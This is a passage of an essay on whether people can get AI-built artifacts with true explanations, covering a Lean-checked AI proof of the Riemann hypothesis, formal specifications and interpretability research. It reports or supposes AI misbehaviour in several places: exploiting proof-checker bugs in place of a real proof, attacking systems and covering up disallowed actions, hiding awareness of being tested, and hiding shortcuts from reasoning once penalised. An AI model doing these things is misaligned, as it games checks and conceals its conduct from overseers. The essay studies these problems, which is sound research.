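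In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in much this way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, before he had mastered much of the mathematics involved. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no readable paper and that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

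A day later, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

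The checkers could contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. In 2026, people found several bugs in the kernel and in other checkers, and some worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he responded by creating con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's code.

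Premise 3 is therefore too strong as Flint states it. Mathematicians had excellent reasons to trust a proof that nobody understood. They didn't have to trust Claude, just as people who use AlphaDev's sorting programs don't have to trust the network that found them. But somebody still had to understand the statement and the checkers. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps the code, shows that two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim and the rest support it. In Flint's terms, the proof is an abstraction layer but not a legible artifact.

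Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same statements and that six checkers accepted it. There is also a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. It is about four times as long as the shorter version, which fits Flint's view that a simple explanation need not be short.

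Explaining the proof took longer than checking it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but its argument depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A readable proof may also differ from the formal one. According to Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined an OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it, so studying the written proof would not teach someone how the formal one works.

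### The need for a formal statement of success

A formal proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose an engineer asked for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order, but forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would meet the requirement.

Mathematicians can make this kind of mistake too. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The formal version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero gives a counterexample. Buzzard also found that, of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, about 38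 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

Some correct statements are themselves hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because experts had already agreed on its formal statement.

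There is no such statement for much of what people want from AI. Nobody has formally defined a picture of a dog, let alone doing what people intend. Even Flint's temperature limit would require a mathematical description of the climate and of how the AI's actions might affect it, and a proof would cover only what that description included. The commenter who proposed formal proof recognised this problem, but wondered whether design would do any better when people can't say exactly what counts as success.

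Design may have one advantage here. Another commenter pointed out that an explanation lets people check both whether a design does what the designer intended and whether the designer left out something important. For instance, a nurse who read how a hospital's scheduling program worked might notice that it ignored the time staff need to hand over patients. A proof that the program met its formal specification would not reveal this problem if the specification had also left out that time.

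## Ways to get an artifact together with a true explanation

Formal proof needs a formal statement of success, so people will need some other kind of explanation for most of what they want from AI. They could work one out after training, change the training so that the network is easier to explain, or have a computer build a system and its explanation together. *Search versus design* favors the last option. Flint thinks explaining a system after it is built is much harder, because engineers who are still building can avoid versions that would be hard to explain.

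### Explaining a network after training

Some post-hoc explanations cover a single output. One standard method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a model's prediction into a contribution from each input:

prediction = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

For a credit score, c_1 might be the contribution of a person's income and c_2 the contribution of their missed payments. Flint thinks this is useful for checking simple models but doubts it can reveal much about a model that runs a sophisticated algorithm. He also mostly wants explanations of whole systems, so that people don't have to review each action an advanced AI takes.

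He was more excited by Chris Olah's work on networks that classify images. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons and the connections between them, which they called circuits. They could see how a network detects a circle from its curves, a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from its wheels and windows. Some circuits compute simple logic, such as AND or XOR, over visual features.

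Flint hoped this work would succeed quickly, but thought the task was immense. After years of effort, researchers could identify pieces that did elementary logic, in networks that had no memory and only labeled one picture at a time. He expected an advanced AI to contain logic many levels deeper. He thought the difficulty of the work supported his argument.

Two leading teams have since turned away from explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

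One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their makers had disallowed, and investigators need to know why. These reasons are more about how urgently explanations are needed than about whether efforts to find them have failed. They fit Flint's expectation that full explanations would take a long time, but they don't show that such explanations are unattainable.

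Other researchers have become more optimistic. Early work on circuits had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated things. If so, people would have to untangle the network before studying it, usually by training a second model. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata worked with Olah on the original circuits research and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

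In the image network that the early researchers studied, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, suggest that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, leaving 2–4% that nobody yet understands. A neuron that seems to detect unrelated things has often developed through sensible steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

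Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But other studies have found similar things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models.

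If these results hold up, the parts of a trained network are much easier to understand than Flint expected in 2020, but the whole network may not be. In a network with a million neurons, 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained neurons. Someone would still have to explain how the rest work together, which is the glue that Flint's definition limits.

### Shaping the network during training

Mike Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks for medical predictions so that a decision tree could imitate them. A decision tree is a series of simple questions that ends in a prediction, and doctors can read one easily. The method, called tree regularization, adds a penalty to the training objective:

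L(w) + λ · C(w)

L(w) is the usual error. C(w) is lower when a simple tree can imitate the network's outputs, and λ sets how much this matters.

Flint had hoped for a network that matched a simple story, and was disappointed. On one yes-or-no task, the tree agreed with the network on about 85–90% of test cases, so it was no help in understanding the other 10–15%. Flint's more basic objection was that the penalty affects only outputs, so the network's internal structure need not resemble the tree even if the two agree on every case.

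Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, commented that researchers can also use a post-hoc method, which inspects a finished model, to shape the network by making the method's output part of the training objective. In his example, relaxed adversarial training, an overseer uses such tools to judge whether a model meets some condition, and training rewards the model for meeting it. Progress on post-hoc explanation could therefore help with training too. However, training may improve the tool's results only by changing the network so that the tool no longer works properly on it.

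Another option is to limit the network's structure without rewarding any explanation. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This comes close to Flint's limit on glue, because each neuron has few connections to explain. It also resembles the penalty on connections that made simulated evolution produce modules.

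The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting performance too much. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model ends quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to select the matching closing mark.

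A circuit for counting brackets provided a harder test of whether the explanation was true. The model has to decide whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Roughly, with b opening brackets in n tokens (words or symbols):

signal = b / n

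A nested list with two opening brackets gives a signal of 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.1 after 20, the same as a simple list with one bracket after 10. So if the explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence for an explanation than its plausibility. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. The researchers also fooled the model in the other direction by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list.

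A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights also have their own explanations, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked three that looked simple, and their account of the bracket circuit still left out components with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, which would rule out building the most capable models this way.

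This matters for Rudin's argument that accurate models people can interpret usually exist. Flint drew the hopeful conclusion from her work that interpretable models mainly require a one-time effort by researchers to invent good algorithms for finding them. With sparse transformers, companies would pay extra every time they trained or used a model. Better methods could reduce that cost, and the researchers working on sparse transformers see a lot of room for improvement.

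They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text and used the bridges to carry the change to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to end the text with the other mark. So sparse models might help explain particular behaviors of ordinary ones, such as deception. The researchers acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

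### Why a convincing explanation may be false

In an earlier post about Christiano's work, Flint used the motion of the planets to show how training a model to explain itself could go wrong, even though that approach might seem easier.

Suppose people had invented machine learning before anyone discovered Newton's laws. They record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately far into the future. The network has presumably captured the laws in some form, but nobody can read them off its parameters. So its makers train it to write a description of what is going on as well. They can't compare this description with the true laws, because they don't know them. All they can do is reward descriptions that are short and seem plausible:

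reward = accuracy of the predicted positions + plausibility of the description

The plausibility term doesn't depend on how the network makes its predictions. If people were sure that planets moved in perfect circles, they might give a higher reward to an explanation based on circles than to one based on gravity. Training could then produce a network that predicts the planets' motion very well but explains its predictions with whatever people already believe.

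Christiano calls the laws inaccessible information in this situation, because the network may use them but its makers have no reliable way to reward it for reporting them. What Alice will say next is accessible, because people can wait and compare it with the prediction, but what she is thinking is inaccessible because they can't check it that way.

The astronomers could partly solve this problem by calculating the planets' positions from the description alone and rewarding descriptions that gave the right answers. Newton's laws would do very well on this test. But the test would only show that the description was true of the planets. The network might still be using another method that would fail for a new comet. There is also no similar calculation for Alice's thoughts.

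Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train explanations without rewarding plausibility. One language model, V, turns the activity inside a target model (a list of numbers, h) into text. Another, R, tries to recover the numbers from the text. Training reduces the error:

error = distance between h and R(V(h))

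The text therefore has to carry information about the target model. It could still be false as people would read it, because V and R could in principle develop a private code. In practice, the explanations became more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the explanations showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The best reason to believe these findings is that the researchers supported them with independent methods. But the method describes what the model represents at one moment and doesn't explain the mechanism behind it.

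Christiano asked in a comment on Flint's essay whether an artifact works because of its story or because of the evaluation. If an engineer uses a theory of loads to choose the beams for a bridge, the bridge stands because of the theory. Another builder could arrive at an identical bridge by trying beams until one held and writing about loads afterwards, but that account would have had no part in making the bridge stand. Christiano said that most practical artifacts involve some of each. He worried that if a search looked for a model and a helpful story together, the story still wouldn't be the reason the model worked, and the model might be just as unsafe.

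Flint had not thought of the story as a cause. An air conditioner's manual doesn't make the machine run, and the maker may write it last, but it's useful if it truly explains how the machine works. But he agreed that searching over pairs of artifacts and stories would fail, because a search algorithm doesn't understand its candidates and so can't judge whether a story about one of them is true. He thought people would need a process that builds the artifact and its story piece by piece, or something else entirely.

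This conclusion is a little too strong. The work on sparse transformers shows that people can test a story without already knowing the truth, by disabling the parts the story describes or by using it to predict failures. A search could include such tests in its score. But it would then favor stories that passed those tests, and some of those stories might be false.

Training could also make a model's written reasoning, which people already use as a source of information, less informative. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. If it hid the shortcuts, people would learn less from its reasoning, even though the reasoning would look better.

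Hubinger's suggestion carries the same risk, though perhaps less of it. A model might change what it writes without much changing the computation behind it, so a penalty on internal structure could be harder to get around.

### Automating design

Flint himself proposes building computer systems that produce artifacts together with helpful stories. Researchers would have to learn what makes a story helpful to people and how a computer could write one while building the artifact. He finds factorization the most mysterious part, because nobody knows how to make a computer divide a messy construction into sensible pieces. Besides modifying machine learning, he suggests watching engineers at work and automating some or all of what they do. He also sees a possible link with factored cognition, a hypothesis by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Christiano that human thinking can be divided into short episodes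 with limited communication between them.

Rohin Shah thought the proposal looked similar to existing schemes that keep a human in the loop. In those schemes, people tell an AI system what they want and check that things are going as expected. A natural way to check would be to read a story the system produced. If the similarity is close, Flint's proposal has the same problem as the astronomers' network, because people who approve stories may end up rewarding the convincing ones.

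One commenter also doubted that design could compete with search, saying that very smart people had tried for a long time to build sophisticated AI systems without search and had little success until they used it on a very large scale. Flint thought this was a fair summary of recent decades, but pointed out that engineers had designed much of the software in self-driving cars and used search only for perception and parts of planning. He conceded that automating design might be equivalent to the whole problem of AI, but hoped it was easier, because automated design would only have to match what machine learning can already produce.

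Christiano's main reason for optimism about design was that AI systems might do the designing, so design could use large amounts of computing power, as search does. He thought it was completely unclear whether this would beat search, and he continued to prepare for a future in which people relied on dangerous kinds of search. He said he would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless enough.

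AI systems now do a kind of design when they write code. A language model is an opaque product of search, but its code can have named functions, comments and documentation, just as a person's can. That weakens premise 4, that design can't scale with computing power. It also gives people a better way to check the stories. For example, if a comment describes a function as removing duplicate names from a list, a programmer can read the code to verify that.

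FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in a comparison Anthropic published that November. Whether a maintainer would accept the code is closer to Flint's standard than whether it passes its tests, because maintainers have to maintain the code afterwards. But it doesn't directly measure how easy the code is to understand, since a maintainer might reject a clear change because the project didn't need it, or accept one without fully understanding it.

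Even perfectly legible code would let people understand only the code, not the AI that wrote it. That may be enough when people rely only on the code, as with AlphaDev's sorting programs. It's less reassuring if the AI writes code faster than anyone can read it, or has a reason to hide a flaw from reviewers. When an AI runs a company's computer systems or negotiates for a customer, people rely on the AI's own decisions, which can't be explained by reviewing code it has written.

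Some products will also be opaque. If someone asked a coding system for a program that tells cats from dogs, it would probably write a short script that trains a neural network. A programmer could understand every line of the script and still not know how the network recognizes a dog.
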